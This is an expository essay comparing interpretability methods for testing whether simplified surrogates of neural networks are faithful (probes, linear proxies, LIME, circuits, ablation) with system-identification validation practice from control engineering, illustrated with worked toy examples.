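# Testing whether simplified explanations of neural networks are faithful, by the standards of system identification

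## Surrogates of neural networks and models of physical systems

Interpretability is the study of what trained neural networks have learned and how they arrive at their outputs. A large network performs billions of arithmetic operations to produce a single answer, so researchers usually explain it through a surrogate, which is something smaller that behaves in roughly the same way, such as a linear formula or a short list of components. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the term to every explanation of a network, and defines a surrogate as a simpler computational description that can be used to answer chosen questions about the original.

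A surrogate leaves things out, and what it leaves out may matter. Control engineers face the same problem when they fit simple models to aircraft wings, distillation columns and power amplifiers, and then have to decide whether to rely on them. They call this work system identification. Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, date its beginnings for linear systems to the late 1950s, and the field has since developed a fairly standard set of tests. Interpretability researchers agree much less on how to test a surrogate. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability, the branch that looks for a network's internal mechanisms, as "largely a qualitative science" that relies on human judgement.

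### Inside a neural network

A feedforward network, the plainest kind, passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result:

h(k) = σ( W(k)·h(k−1) + b(k) )

Here h(0) is the input, k counts the layers, W(k) and b(k) hold the weights and constants of layer k, and σ is the nonlinear function. A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The entries of h(k) are the activations of layer k, one for each neuron. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the outputs fit the training data. After training, these parameters stay fixed.

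Most language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position a vector of numbers, called the residual stream at that position. (Engineers use "residual" for something unrelated, the error that a fitted model leaves.) In each layer, attention heads score how relevant positions are to one another, turn the scores into weights that sum to 1, and add a weighted mix of information from those positions to the stream. A small feedforward network, the MLP, then processes each position separately and adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream at any depth as the starting vector plus everything that heads and MLPs have added so far, setting aside a rescaling step. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can speak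 of the contribution of a single head.

At the end, the network converts the last vector into one number, called an output logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next, and the probability grows exponentially with the logit. For example, if the logit for "Paris" exceeds the logit for "Rome" by 2, the network gives "Paris" about 7.4 times the probability of "Rome".

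### What researchers put in the network's place

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. Suppose a researcher runs a thousand sentences through a network, records the activations at layer 10 and trains a linear classifier to predict from them whether each sentence's subject is plural. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the information is present at layer 10. Barez and colleagues describe early studies that used probes for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length. A probe isn't trained to reproduce the network's output, and a layer can contain information that the network doesn't use.

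A linear proxy does imitate the output. It is a linear function, usually with a constant added, that someone fits to the network's own answers. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a small network to predict people's medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear proxy g to the network f. To score the match he used the share of the network's output variance that the proxy explains:

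λ = 1 − (average of (f − g)²) / (variance of f)

The score λ is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a proxy that does no better than always predicting the network's average output. On the insurance data it was 0.92, but the proxy explained only 67 per cent of the variance in actual costs, against 87 per cent for the network and 78 per cent for an ordinary linear regression that Eshbaugh fitted directly to the data. So a proxy can match a network closely and still lose the network's advantage over a simpler model. This is not in itself a defect for an interpretability researcher, who is studying the network and not the insurance market, but it does rule out using λ as evidence about the market.

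Eshbaugh's proxy covers all inputs, whereas a local proxy covers only the neighbourhood of one input. For ReLU networks, a local proxy can be exact. *REALM* (2026) explains that such a network divides its input space into cells with flat sides and computes a linear function plus a constant inside each cell. The number of cells grows rapidly with depth, until almost every input can have its own cell. A researcher then has thousands of exact local explanations but no way to compare them.

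A circuit stays closer to the original network, because it is a subset of the network's own components and the connections between them that supposedly carries out one behaviour. A well-known example is the induction circuit. When a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs" again, many language models predict "Dalloway". Two attention heads together produce this behaviour. The first marks each token with the token before it, and the second finds a token marked "Mrs" and copies it. The surrogate is the claim that these two heads are enough to produce the behaviour without the hundreds of others.

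Single neurons often make poor units for such accounts, since one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The sparse autoencoder is an attempt to find better units. It learns a large dictionary of directions, or features, and rewrites an activation vector h as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ z1·d1 + z2·d2 + … + zm·dm, with most of the z equal to zero

Training minimizes the squared error between h and the sum, plus a penalty on the total size of the coefficients z, which pushes most of them to zero. The dictionary has more entries than h has numbers, often several times more. An activation vector from the middle of a travel article might be reconstructed as 0.9 times one feature plus 0.4 times another, with all other coefficients at zero. Training does not produce labels for the features, so researchers look at which texts activate the first feature most strongly and infer one, perhaps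 "French place names".

A sparse autoencoder describes a vector at one point in the network, while a transcoder describes a step of computation. The transcoder takes the input of a layer, usually an MLP, and predicts the layer's output using a similar sparse list of features. For example, if an MLP adds information about basketball to the residual stream in response to a basketball player's name, a good transcoder might have one feature that activates on the name and writes the same information. Researchers can replace the original layers with transcoders, which turns the whole network into a replacement model.

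Ablation belongs with these tools, although it is an experiment and produces no model. The researcher replaces a component's activation with zero, an average, or its value on a different input, and observes how the output changes. Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) mentions an image-generating network in which removing certain neurons made trees or windows disappear from its pictures.

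### How engineers identify a system

In *Perspectives on System Identification*, Ljung defines the subject as building mathematical models of dynamic systems from observed input and output data. In one of his examples, the system, or plant, is a tank of water with an immersion heater in it. The input is the voltage on the heater and the output is the temperature of the water.

A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes system identification as a loop. The engineer designs an experiment and collects data, chooses a set of candidate models and a criterion of fit, calculates the model in the set that fits best, and then tries to show that it is wrong. If the attempt succeeds, the engineer revises one of the earlier choices and repeats the loop. With the heater, the first round is likely to fail. A linear model from voltage to temperature will not work, however good the data, because electrical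 power heats the water and power is proportional to the square of the voltage. The engineer therefore changes the candidate set to linear models that take the squared voltage as input, and tries again. Ljung's rule is that this sort of repair should need only high-school physics and take no more than ten minutes.

The simplest models in use make the output a weighted sum of past inputs. With u(t) for the input at time t and y(t) for the measured output, a version with two terms is

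y(t) = b1·u(t−1) + b2·u(t−2) + e(t)

where e(t) is the disturbance, everything that affects the output and does not come from the input: a draught over the tank, noise in the thermometer. The engineer does not know e(t), so the model's prediction is the rest of the formula,

ŷ(t) = b1·u(t−1) + b2·u(t−2)

and the residual is the difference between the measurement and the prediction:

ε(t) = y(t) − ŷ(t)

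If b1 is 0.5, b2 is 0.25 and the last two inputs were both 1, the model predicts 0.75. If the measured output is 0.80, the residual is 0.05. Fitting usually means choosing the b1 and b2 that minimize the sum of squared residuals over the whole experiment.

The residual, the gap between measurement and model, equals the disturbance only if the model has the right form and the right coefficients. Otherwise it also contains modelling errors, as Pelckmans (2015) points out for a simulated output in *System Identification, Lecture 6*. Much of the engineers' testing consists of searching the residuals for traces of these errors.

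No amount of this testing proves a model correct, because any finite set of measurements agrees with countless models that differ elsewhere. Schoukens and Ljung illustrate this with geometry. The two-term model above is a flat plane over the two past inputs, and a few measurements fix a plane everywhere. If the true relation is a curved surface, the measurements give no information about its shape outside the regions measured. Schoukens and Ljung also hold that no model can describe the true system perfectly. Validation can reveal a conflict with the data or with prior knowledge, or show that the model fails at its intended purpose. A model that passes has not yet been refuted on the data and for the purpose tested.

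A model can pass validation tests and still be inadequate for its intended use. In the lecture slides *Identification, Model Validation and Control*, Ljung takes a plant that responds with two lags, one of 1 second and one of 0.05 seconds. A model with a single lag fits the data well and passes the validation tests. Ljung then uses that model to design an aggressive controller, which has to act on changes as fast as 10 cycles per second, and the plant is unstable under this controller. The missing lag starts to matter at about 3 cycles per second, inside the range that the controller needs. The same model might have worked well for a slower controller. Ljung distinguishes identification, which finds the best model in a given class, from validation, which tests whether that model is good enough.

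### Where the comparison is close

Most of this procedure applies when the system being modelled is a trained neural network. A researcher who fits a probe or a transcoder also picks inputs, records the outputs, chooses a class of candidate models (linear classifiers, sparse dictionaries of a certain size) and minimises an error. Ljung warns against being impressed by a good fit when the class of models was very flexible. This warning applies at least as much to a dictionary with a hundred thousand features as to a model of a water tank.

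The mathematics can match quite closely too. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, writes as a control engineer and treats a trained network as a nonlinear system whose internal state is the list of all its hidden activations. He picks an input, called the operating point, and works out how the state responds to small changes in that input and how the output responds to small changes in the state. His smallest example has one input, four hidden neurons and one output. At the input 0.5, the four neurons respond to a small nudge with factors of 0.740, −0.238, 0.464 and 0.073, so a nudge of 0.01 moves the first neuron by about 0.0074 and the last by less than a tenth of that. At a different operating point, both the factors and the ranking of the neurons change. Similarly, Schoukens and Ljung show measurements of a fighter's wing in which the resonance frequency and the damping shift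 as the shaking gets stronger, because of friction and gaps in the bolts that hold a missile to the wing. A linear model of the wing is good for one level of shaking, much as a local proxy is good for one neighbourhood of inputs. Moon's examples show that the tools can be applied to a network, but they are too small to show that the tools scale to a language model.

Interpretability researchers constantly work with candidate classes that are too simple to contain the true system, and engineers who work on nonlinear plants also face this problem. Schoukens and Ljung consider the resulting errors hard to avoid with nonlinear systems, and often larger than the noise. Some of the classical theory then no longer holds, including the usual formulas for a model's uncertainty.

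### Where it breaks down

Unlike a noisy physical plant, a trained network returns the same activations and logits every time it receives the same input, apart from rounding differences on some hardware. (A chatbot's answers vary because the software draws each token at random from the probabilities the network computes.) The disturbance e(t) in the formulas above is therefore zero, and if a surrogate receives everything that the network receives, its entire residual is its own error. Tests that engineers designed to tell model error from noise need to be interpreted differently when the plant is a network.

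The second difference is that the equations are already available. An engineer identifying a plant does not have its true description, but a researcher studying a network has every weight, at least if the developer has released the weights or employs the researcher. Olah compares this with neuroscience, where mapping the connections between neurons is a major undertaking and even a finished map would lack the strengths of those connections. The network researcher still lacks a description small enough to understand. Engineers call deriving a small model from a large known one "model reduction". Ljung considers it closely related to system identification but notes that it involves no estimation from data. Most surrogates fall between the two, because the full model is known but researchers still fit the small one to samples of its behaviour.

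The inside of a network is also easier to manipulate than the inside of a physical system. A few lines of code can set any activation to any value, whereas the operator of a distillation column can change the feed and the heating but cannot hold one tray at an arbitrary composition while the rest of the column keeps running. Olah lists this access among the advantages of studying neural networks over studying brains, where comparable interventions required a major advance in method. It makes direct tests of claims about internal parts routine, while such tests are rare or expensive in a plant.

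Data are also much easier to collect from a neural network than from an industrial plant. Plant experiments take time, wear out equipment and interrupt production, so a good deal of engineering theory is about how to learn as much as possible from a short experiment. Olah says it is not unusual to record every neuron's response to millions of images, and if the first recording missed something, the same neurons can be recorded again, unchanged. Even so, researchers can test only a small fraction of the possible inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different ten-token texts, so they still have to choose which ones to try.

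Time matters less in neural networks than in physical systems. The water in a tank is still warm from the last hour's heating, whereas a feedforward network keeps nothing from one input to the next. Moon has to set the term for the system's memory to zero before the standard formulas apply. A language model does have a kind of memory when it writes a long text, since each token it produces becomes part of its next input.

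The most consequential difference is what people want from the model. According to Ljung, the typical use is prediction or control, and a model that predicts well enough is adequate whether or not its parts correspond to anything in the plant. Engineers once talked more about finding the "true system", but over the decades most came to treat identification as approximation. Interpretability researchers often claim more. When they publish a circuit, they usually mean that the network really computes its answer that way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this attitude scientific realism, the search for the one true algorithm, and prefers a pragmatic view in which explanations are models for predicting and manipulating the network. It also accepts realism if the evidence singles out one algorithm from its rivals.

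The contrast is not absolute, because engineers also build models from physical laws. A coefficient in such a model stands for something real, such as the friction of a wheel on the road, so they care whether its fitted value is the true one. Schoukens and Ljung caution that a flaw anywhere in the physical equations can distort the fitted values. A researcher who interprets the parts of a surrogate is in roughly the same position, and a good match between the surrogate's outputs and the network's does not show that the interpretation is right.

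### A toy network

A network small enough to check by hand makes these matters concrete. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of the other. Its output is

f = 2·x1 + x1·x2

ReLU neurons can produce this function exactly on the four possible inputs. One way is to add ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(−x1 − x2) to 2·x1 and subtract 1. The surrogate is the linear proxy

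g = 2·x1

which keeps the first term and drops the product.

| x1 | x2 | Network f | Surrogate g | Error f − g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

The four outputs average to zero, so the variance of f is the average of their squares, (9 + 1 + 9 + 1)/4 = 5. Every error is 1 or −1, so the average squared error is 1. g explains 1 − 1/5, or 80 per cent, of the variance by the formula Eshbaugh uses.

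No other linear function does better, with or without a constant, because over the four inputs the product x1·x2 averages to zero and is uncorrelated with both x1 and x2. More data would not help, since the table already contains every input the network can receive.

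## Stating the claim and choosing inputs that could refute it

Whether 80 per cent is a good score for the proxy 2·x1 depends on the proxy's intended use. The proxy always has the same sign as the toy network's output, so it is perfect for predicting whether the output is positive. It is useless for predicting the effect of changing x2, because it does not include x2. Engineers decide what a model is for before they design the experiment, and researchers testing an explanation of a network need to do the same.

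### Questions, candidates and errors

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a general way to write the intended use down. The researcher makes three choices: a distribution μ of questions about the network, a class E of admissible explanations, and a measure D of how far a wrong answer is from the right one. Some questions concern the network as it stands, such as its output on a particular input. Others concern an altered network, such as its output when one activation is held at zero. The risk of an explanation e is its average error over questions q drawn from μ:

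L(e) = average of D( true answer to q, answer derived from e )

For the toy network, let the questions be "what is the output on this input?", with the four inputs equally likely. Let E be the linear functions and D the squared difference. The risk of 2·x1 is then 1. No linear function does better, so 1 is also the lowest risk in the class, which the paper calls the residual risk. A high residual risk means that no function in the class fits well, so further fitting won't help. Adding an x1·x2 term to the functions in the class would reduce the residual risk to zero.

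Standard interpretability scores fit the same mould, although researchers often leave some of the choices unstated:

| Score | Questions | Candidates | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Which label belongs to these activations? | Linear classifiers | Wrong labels |
| Circuit faithfulness | What is the output when everything outside the circuit is ablated? | Subsets of the network's components and connections | Distance between the two output distributions |

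The distance in the last row is usually the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

A researcher can still choose questions that make a favourite explanation look good. The paper concedes this and requires only that the researcher report the choice. For example, a researcher who compared only three candidate circuits should tell readers that limiting the comparison to those three was an assumption.

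### Four claims about a network

Call the toy network's two ReLU neurons h1 and h2:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(−x1 − x2), f = 2·x1 + h1 + h2 − 1

The weakest claim about this network is that its activations contain certain information. A linear probe could read the sum x1 + x2 perfectly from the hidden neurons, because it equals h1 − h2. But the output layer adds the two neurons, and h1 + h2 is 2 whether the sum is +2 or −2. So a probe can find the sign of the sum even though the sign has no effect on the output through these neurons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists a common failure of this kind, in which a researcher shows that a concept can be decoded and then reports that the network computes it.

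Another claim is that a surrogate reproduces the network's output. The evidence comes from comparing their outputs over a stated set of inputs, without examining the network's internals.

A researcher has to intervene on a component before claiming that the network uses it. Holding h1 at zero lowers the output on the input (1, 1) from 3 to 1 but doesn't change it on the other three inputs. The network therefore uses h1 on only one of the four inputs, and a researcher who tested just the other three would have wrongly concluded that it doesn't use h1.

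The most ambitious claim is that the network computes its output in a particular way. The wiring above detects when x1 and x2 agree. A different network could detect when they disagree:

k1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), k2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), f = 2·x1 + 1 − k1 − k2

Both networks give the same output on all four inputs, so a surrogate that matches one network's outputs also matches the other's. A perfect score on outputs is therefore no evidence about which of the two computations is being performed. Distinguishing them requires evidence about the intermediate values.

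None of these four claims is about the world that supplied the training data, but it is easy to slip into making a claim that is. Eshbaugh designed his experiments to expose this mistake. His linearity score λ, the share of a network's output variance that the best linear proxy reproduces, is a rescaled version of the risk above. He first checked it on artificial data, where the target was x·sin(x) plus a little noise for x between −4 and 4. The network learned this curve well, explaining 98 per cent of the variance. The curve is symmetric about zero, so the best straight line through it is flat, and λ was −0.01.

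The more surprising result was on the insurance data, where the surrogate matched the network closely but fell 11 points short of ordinary linear regression in predicting actual costs. Some shortfall is expected, because ordinary regression finds the linear function that best fits the data, and a linear function fitted to anything else can at most tie with it on the same data. The size of the gap is harder to explain. With exact fits and a single dataset, it would equal the part of the network's own error that follows a linear trend. But the network's total error is only 13 points, and training should have removed a trend that simple. Differences between samples or an imperfect fit of the surrogate probably explain some of the gap. The abstract also mentions several cases in which faithful surrogates lose to linear baselines, but the tables include a linear baseline for only two datasets,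 and the surrogate is faithful on only one of them.

Eshbaugh's third experiment used house prices in California. He trained a network on the middle 80 per cent of the income range, then tested it and its linear proxy in that range and in the poorest and richest tenths. In the middle range λ was about 0.65, and the proxy's typical error in predicting prices was 0.72, against 0.52 for the network. In the richest tenth λ was again about 0.65, but the proxy predicted prices better than the network, with an error of 0.84 against 0.93. The proxy imitated the network equally well in both ranges, but the network itself was less accurate in the richest tenth, and λ does not measure that accuracy. In the poorest tenth λ fell to 0.29, so how well the proxy described the network also depended on the inputs.

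### Inputs that cannot refute a model

A test supports a model only if the model could have failed it. Engineers discuss this in terms of excitation, the degree to which the test inputs exercise the behaviour the model is supposed to describe.

One of Ljung's two examples of an inadequate input is a sum of two sine waves driving a linear plant. The plant can only rescale and delay each wave, so once it has settled, the experiment yields two numbers per wave, four in all. A second-order linear model has four adjustable coefficients and can match any four such numbers. Even if the plant were tenth-order, the experiment would never refute the second-order model, however long it ran.

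In the other example, the input takes only two values. Suppose the engineer switches the water heater between 0 and 10 volts. Its power is proportional to the squared voltage, so it is 0 or 100 in suitable units. A linear model that multiplies the voltage by 10 also gives 0 and 100. At 5 volts the model predicts 50 and the true power is 25, but the experiment never applies 5 volts. A straight line can match any curve at two points, so a two-valued input cannot reveal a static nonlinearity at the system's input.

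The two wirings of the toy network also give identical outputs when x1 and x2 are each +1 or −1. If x1 and x2 are both set to 0, however, the first wiring gives −1 and the second gives +1. This difference is irrelevant to a claim about behaviour on the four permitted inputs, but it gives anyone making a claim about the mechanism an easy way to tell the two wirings apart.

With language models, the gaps are usually less obvious. Suppose a probe for plural subjects is trained and tested on sentences in which every plural subject follows a number word, as in "the two dogs". The probe may have learned to detect number words instead. More sentences of the same kind will raise confidence in the probe without showing which of the two it detects, but a few dozen sentences beginning "the dogs" would show this.

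Schoukens and Ljung describe two industrial experiments on the high-pressure fuel system of a diesel engine, which had three inputs, including engine speed, and one output, the fuel pressure. Each experiment lasted 10 minutes and gave 60,000 samples. The engineers designed the input for one experiment to spread the operating points over the whole working range, and used ramps and waves of changing frequency for the other. They fitted a patchwork of local linear models to each dataset, and both fits had small errors for most of the test. The fit from the ramps and waves also had some large errors, most likely in regions where its experiment had supplied no informative data. The poorer design harmed a more flexible type of model much less, so the harm depends on the type of model as well as on the inputs.

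A model fitted on one set of inputs can fail on another set with similar summary statistics. Schoukens and Ljung also fitted a nonlinear model to an electronic circuit that imitates a mass on a stiffening spring. They tested it with a second signal that had almost the same maximum amplitude and the same distribution of power over frequencies. The model failed because the second signal pushed the circuit's internal state into regions that the first had never reached. When they plotted the errors against the distance from the states covered by the first signal, the large errors occurred far from those states. Researchers can easily make the same plot for a neural network because they can record its internal state directly. They would collect the activations on the prompts used for fitting, then measure how far the activations on other prompts fall outside the region those cover.

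### The best linear approximation

When the candidate class contains the true system and there is no noise, the choice of inputs affects only whether the experiment can find the right answer. When the class is too simple, the choice of inputs changes which answer is right. Schoukens, Vaes and Pintelon (2016), in *Linear System Identification in a Nonlinear Setting*, define the best linear approximation of a nonlinear system as the linear model G that minimizes the average squared error

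average of | y(t) − G·u(t) |²

where the average runs over the random input u. The input distribution is part of the definition. Least squares tolerates large errors where inputs are rare, because they add little to the total, so the fit is good where inputs are common.

Schoukens and colleagues demonstrate this with the arctangent, a curve that is steep near zero and flattens out on both sides. The best-fitting line is steeper for a normally distributed input, which spends most of its time near zero, than for a sine wave, which spends more time near its extremes.

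The effect is easy to calculate for the cubic y = u³. The best slope is the average of u·y divided by the average of u². The four inputs below all have a variance of 1.

| Distribution of the input u | Best slope | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.0 | 60% |
| Uniform | 1.8 | 84% |
| Sine wave | 1.5 | 90% |
| +1 or −1 with equal chance | 1.0 | 100% |

Every row uses the same plant. Someone who tested it only with inputs of +1 and −1 would find that a linear model fits perfectly, but its slope would be a third of the slope that normally distributed inputs would give.

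Collecting more data of the same kind does not expose the problem. Ljung (2001) shows in *Estimating Linear Time-Invariant Models of Nonlinear Time-Varying Systems* that the standard linear methods can always produce a linear model that passes their own tests, whatever the true system, and that the stated uncertainty shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. The model is a linear equivalent of the system for the input used, and Ljung warns that it may be useless for another. Schoukens and colleagues advise making at least part of the experiment closely resemble the signals that the model will receive in use, and using the rest to excite the system richly enough.

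The toy network behaves like the cubic. If a researcher runs every test with x2 fixed at 1, the output is 2·x1 + x1, and the surrogate 3·x1 fits with zero error. But when x2 is −1, the surrogate is wrong by 2. Over all four inputs, its average squared error is 2, against a variance of 5, so it explains only 60 per cent of the variance. A partial imbalance in the inputs can also mislead. If x2 is 1 in nine tests out of ten, the best linear surrogate is 2.8·x1, which explains 96 per cent of the variance on those tests but 67 per cent when all inputs are equally common.

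### Local proxies and their neighbourhoods

LIME, a popular method for explaining single predictions, generates many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear proxy to the results, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. The bandwidth setting controls how quickly the weight falls off with distance. The copies and their weights define an input distribution, and the proxy approximates the model on that distribution.

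The distribution may not sit where a user expects. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) analyses a version of LIME for tables of data, in which the copies come from a normal distribution around the average of the data. For a single feature with average m and standard deviation s, and a bandwidth v around the input x, the weighted copies centre on

( v²·m + s²·x ) / ( v² + s² )

If v and s are equal, this is halfway between the input and the average. An explanation for a patient aged 70, in a dataset with an average age of 40, would then rest on copies centred on age 55. The paper also proves that when the explained model is linear, LIME's coefficients are on average proportional to the true slopes. But the ratio depends on the bandwidth and on where the input falls within the data, so the raw size of a coefficient partly reflects LIME's settings.

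*s-LIME* (2022) reports that the usual software sets the bandwidth to 0.75 with no stated reason, and that other values can change an explanation drastically. At 0.1, every coefficient became zero, presumably because the copies were so spread out that the narrow weighting left almost nothing to fit. On examples from a wine dataset, the linear proxy accounted for at most 60 per cent of the model's variation in the neighbourhood.

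LIME for tables also sorts each feature into bins before fitting, so its explanations take the form "feature 3 being between 1.5 and 7.8 is important". *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that the explanation depends only on which bins the input falls into. Two patients aged 61 and 79 would receive the same explanation if they shared an age bin and matched on everything else, even if the model gave them very different predictions. In LIME's favour, the paper also proves that features the model doesn't use get a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise.

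Before anyone can test a local proxy, researchers need to state which neighbourhood it covers and how well it fits there. Some claims don't require sampling. For a very small change in the input to a ReLU network, a researcher can calculate the slopes exactly from the weights. LIME is for larger changes, and the researcher has to choose their size and directions.

### Ablation as part of the question

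Testing a circuit raises the same problem inside the network. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and replaces the missing activations with other values. These values feed into the circuit, so choosing them is another way of choosing inputs.

The most studied circuit is the one Wang, Variengien and colleagues described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). It is in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads, and the task is indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the network should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small does so on roughly 80 per cent of prompts, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). Wang and colleagues attributed the behaviour to 26 heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, S-inhibition heads use this to suppress the repeated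 name, and name-mover heads copy the other name to the output.

Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by three criteria. A circuit is faithful if, with everything else ablated, it performs the task about as well as the whole network. It is complete if it includes everything the network uses for the task, which they checked by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full network and comparing how performance changed. It is minimal if it contains no superfluous heads. They concluded that the results supported their account but also pointed to gaps in it. This was an unusually thorough test of a language model circuit at the time.

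Their faithfulness score uses the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one:

score = 100 × (average logit difference of the circuit) / (average logit difference of the full network)

They replaced the ablated heads' activations with averages from prompts containing three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These prompts have the same grammar as the originals but no repeated name. With this substitution, the circuit scored 87 per cent.

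Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the measurement with small changes of method. They identify six choices that go into any such test, including what to ablate, what to put in its place and at which token positions. Among seven earlier works that they compared, no two had made the same six choices. For the indirect object circuit, they found these effects on the score:

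| Change of method | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate single connections instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% when limited to the circuit's token positions |
| Substitute activations from one other prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those outside the circuit's specification | Lower |
| Take the average over more prompts | Higher |
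| Calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average | Much higher |

A score above 100 per cent is also a failure of faithfulness, because the circuit then favours the right name more strongly than the network does. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of connections but tested it as a set of heads. Ablating connections at the specified positions matches their hypothesis most closely, yet it moved the score further from 100 per cent, which is awkward for their claim. The effect of substituting a single prompt was statistically clear when Miller and colleagues ablated whole heads, but not when they ablated connections.

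Several of these effects can be expected from simple arithmetic. For example, one circuit in the toy network's first wiring keeps only the direct path from x1 and ablates the neurons h1 and h2, which each average 0.5 over the four inputs. The variance explained by this circuit depends on what replaces the neurons' values, and all three of the following results are correct. Substituting the averages gives the output 2·x1, which explains 80 per cent of the variance. Substituting zeros gives 2·x1 − 1, which explains 60 per cent. Substituting the neurons' values from a randomly chosen input also gives 60 per cent, because those values add variation of their own.

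The order of averaging also matters. Suppose that the full network has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. The ratio of the averages is 100 per cent, while the average of the ratios, 75 and 200 per cent, is 137.5 per cent. The circuit is off by 1 on both prompts, but the published score uses the ratio of the averages, in which these errors cancel. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the real circuit varied widely between prompts, with some in the tens of thousands of per cent. These extremes reflect the formula more than the circuit, since the ratio becomes very large when the full network barely prefers one name to the other. But the scores for the middle half of the prompts also varied widely, and Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but unfaithful on many single prompts. They recommend reporting the worst case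 along with the average.

Miller and colleagues then examined a tiny transformer whose workings were known because other researchers had compiled it directly from a program. At each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. The only useful information one of its connections carries is the position of each token. Positions are the same in every text, so the connection looks unnecessary when its activations are replaced with those from another text, but essential when they are replaced with zeros, which destroy the position information. An earlier study had used zeros to define the correct circuit, then graded three automatic circuit-finding methods that substituted activations from other texts, and all three fell short. When Miller and colleagues instead defined the correct circuit by substituting from other texts, and made all three methods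 work on connections, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". If an explanation of GPT-2 is meant to include how the network decides that a name should come next, the researcher should use zeros, because averages over similar prompts preserve that decision. If the explanation takes that decision for granted and covers only how the network picks which name, the researcher should use the averages. Matching the ablation to the claim removes much of the arbitrariness, but neither claim determines whether to substitute an average or the values from a single prompt. Miller and colleagues accept that there is often no clearly correct choice, and in such cases a researcher can report both.

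*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the ablation as part of the distribution of questions, which should be declared in full, and uses a small example to show that a wider range of questions can rule out circuits that a narrower test accepts. An input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If the only test is to ablate everything outside the candidate circuit to zero and compare outputs, then A alone, B alone, and both together all pass. If A is instead held at 1, the real system always outputs 1, but the circuit with B alone still predicts an output equal to X, which is wrong when X is 0. Holding B at 1 eliminates the circuit with A alone in the same way. The right interventions are easy to see in this example, but in a large network, where a backup path may be active on some inputs and inactive on others, nobody knows in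 advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

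## Predicting new data, one step at a time and in free run

A model with enough adjustable coefficients can reproduce the data used to fit it and still predict new data poorly. Engineers therefore keep some measurements back for testing. *Simulate and Predict Identified Model Output*, an example from the engineering software company MathWorks, splits a recording of 300 samples roughly in half, fits a model to the first half and tests it on the second. NI's *Validating Models (Advanced Signal Processing Toolkit or Control Design and Simulation Module)* requires separate test data. It adds that the best test would be to use the model under real conditions, but that arbitrary changes to the inputs of a chemical plant might cause an explosion.

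The usual score compares the model's errors with those of a constant:

r = ‖y − ŷ‖ / ‖y − average of y‖,  fit = 100·(1 − r)

Here y is the list of measured outputs, ŷ is the list of predictions, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. A fit of 100 is perfect, and a fit of 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Singh (2019) points out in *System Identification fitness criterion (NRMSE vs NMSE)* that r² is smaller than r whenever r is below 1, so it makes the same error look smaller. Interpretability researchers mostly report the share of variance explained, which is 1 − r². For the toy network, the proxy 2·x1 explains 80 per cent of the variance, but its fit by the engineers' formula is only 55.

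### One-step prediction and simulation

Held-out data can test a model of a plant in two ways. In one-step prediction, the model receives the measured outputs up to the present and predicts the next one. In free-run simulation, it receives only the inputs and a starting value, and uses its own earlier predictions wherever the formula calls for a past output. MathWorks' example is the model

y(t+1) = 0.9·y(t) + 1.5·u(t)

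If the measured output is 16 and the input is 12, the one-step prediction is 0.9·16 + 1.5·12 = 32.4. If a simulation had produced 20 instead of 16, its next value would be 36.

Schoukens and Ljung show how quickly such errors can build up. Suppose the true plant adds a small constant C at every step and the model leaves it out. One-step predictions are always wrong by exactly C, because each new measurement already includes the effect of all the earlier C's. In simulation nothing corrects the model. If the plant simply adds each new input to its old output, the error after t steps is C·t. If the plant gradually forgets its past, like the one with the factor 0.9, the error levels off at ten times C. With C = 0.1:

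| Step | One-step error | Simulation error, plant that forgets nothing | Simulation error, plant with factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 0.99 |

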